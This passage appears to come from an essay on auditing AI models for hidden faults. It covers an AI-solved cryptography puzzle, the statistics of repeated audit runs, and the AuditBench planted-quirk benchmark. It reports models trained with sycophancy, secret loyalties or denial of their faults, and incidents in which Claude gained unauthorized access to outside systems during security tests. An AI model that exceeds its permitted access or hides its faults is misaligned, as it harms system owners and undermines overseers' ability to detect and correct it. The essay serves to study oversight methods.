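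In one recent case, a language model found a cause that people had missed. Several widely used standards for digital signatures depend on numbers called seeds, which the US National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, which came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime employee of the agency. He recalled making the seeds from a humorous sentence, something like a request that he and a colleague get a raise. The sentence would have gone through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding out how the seeds were made.

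In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the story of the sentence. Claude solved it in less than 30 minutes, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock. They tried its output, 20 bytes at a time, until a candidate met the mathematical requirements. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure himself and confirmed the result. For one of the most widely used curves, the clock read 01:52:34 on August 16, 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

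A search over two years, or about 63 million seconds, would cover fewer than 10<sup>12</sup> numbers even with 10,000 candidates for each second. Twenty bytes can represent roughly 10<sup>48</sup> numbers, so the chance of hitting a given seed by accident is less than 1 in 10<sup>36</sup>. A match is therefore strong enough evidence to overcome any sensible prior. Valsorda still can't explain why about half of the valid candidates never appeared in the standards, but this doesn't cast doubt on the main finding.

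This success is limited evidence that language models can find rare causes. A participant had given the human searchers an unusual explanation, but the true one was mundane. Programmers often seed random number generators from the clock, so a diagnostician that gives common causes too much weight would have looked there as well. The case shows the value of starting without a misleading story, although the story may have been in Claude's training data, since people had discussed it online. It is also a single success, and companies have less reason to publicize the puzzles their models fail to solve.

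The problem also suited a model because any guess could be checked exactly. An investigator has no exact way to check a guess that an AI model has a subtle bias.

### What repeated runs add

An auditor can easily rerun an agent, but more attempts make up for a low success rate only if different runs find different faults. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a fault, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 97%. But a 30% average can also mean that every run finds the same 30% of faults, in which case ten runs find no more than one run would.

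In general, each fault has its own probability *p* of being found in a single run, and

share of faults found after *n* runs = average of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> over all faults

The table compares three sets of faults with the same average. The last column gives the share of the first run's findings that recur in a second run.

| Chance of finding each fault in one run | One run | Three runs | Ten runs | Found again |
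|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every fault | 30% | 66% | 97% | 30% |
| 60% for half of them, 0% for the rest | 30% | 47% | 50% | 60% |
| 100% for three in ten, 0% for the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% | 100% |

High agreement between runs can therefore be a bad sign, but we can't tell from agreement how many faults remain. Suppose a system has 100 faults of the kind in the second row. Two runs would find 30 each, with 18 in common. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from such overlaps, and their simplest formula gives 30 × 30 / 18, or 50 faults. The estimate misses the other 50 because they never appear in any run. A novel fault that no agent thinks of would be among them.

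The AuditBench results are consistent with both patterns. Chatting agents caught the sycophantic models in 17 of 64 attempts. If those successes were spread evenly over the four versions, ten attempts on a given version would catch it about 95% of the time. If 16 of the successes came from one version and the other came from a second version, ten attempts would catch a version only about 37% of the time on average.

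Changing the method can help more than repeating it. If successes are evenly spread, two chat-only runs would catch a sycophantic model 46% of the time, compared with 74% for one chat-only run and one with Petri's summaries. For the model that protects animals, replacing the second chat-only run in this way would lower the detection rate by about two percentage points. Each extra run also produces as many as ten more guesses, and in a real audit someone has to work out which are true.

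Anthropic missed an incident that rereading the same transcripts could not have found. In July 2026, it looked for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an agentic search led to a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and this set contained a fourth. Anthropic came across the missing set while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

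Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of the method. A method that catches two thirds of such incidents would still find all four about one time in five. Claude also would not have seen incidents that showed no sign of internet access.

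### How well planted faults stand in for novel ones

Benchmark designers can plant only the faults they have thought of. Those who know the research literature tend to choose faults from it, and the investigating agent was probably trained on the same literature. An agent that works through a list of published concerns would eventually test for sycophancy, invented citations and secret loyalties, so it could do well on AuditBench and still have no way of finding a fault that nobody has thought of.

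Some of AuditBench's behaviors are less open to this objection. Few published lists of AI risks would include defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects, so an agent that names this behavior has probably inferred it from the model's replies. But the benchmark will become less useful for testing whether agents can find unfamiliar faults as newer models learn about its 14 behaviors from their training text. Medical case reports become less useful as tests for the same reason.

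Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training on one behavior leaves a small, readable trace inside a model, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. The large differences between their training methods support this concern. But real faults could be easier to find in one respect, because developers do not usually train models to deny them.

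The judge also gives credit only for the planted quirk, but Llama already had quirks before any were planted. If an agent found one of those instead, the benchmark would count that as a failure, even though the discovery might be more valuable in a real audit.

Faults that arise on their own are a better substitute for unknown ones. Examples include Qwen's invented code runs and the apparent distress that Google's Gemma 3 expresses after several turns of conversation. Researchers could collect faults discovered only after an investigator's training ended, give the investigator each affected model without any hint, and have people judge its reports. They should also include models with no known serious fault, to count false alarms. Even then, the test would cover only faults that somebody had already found.
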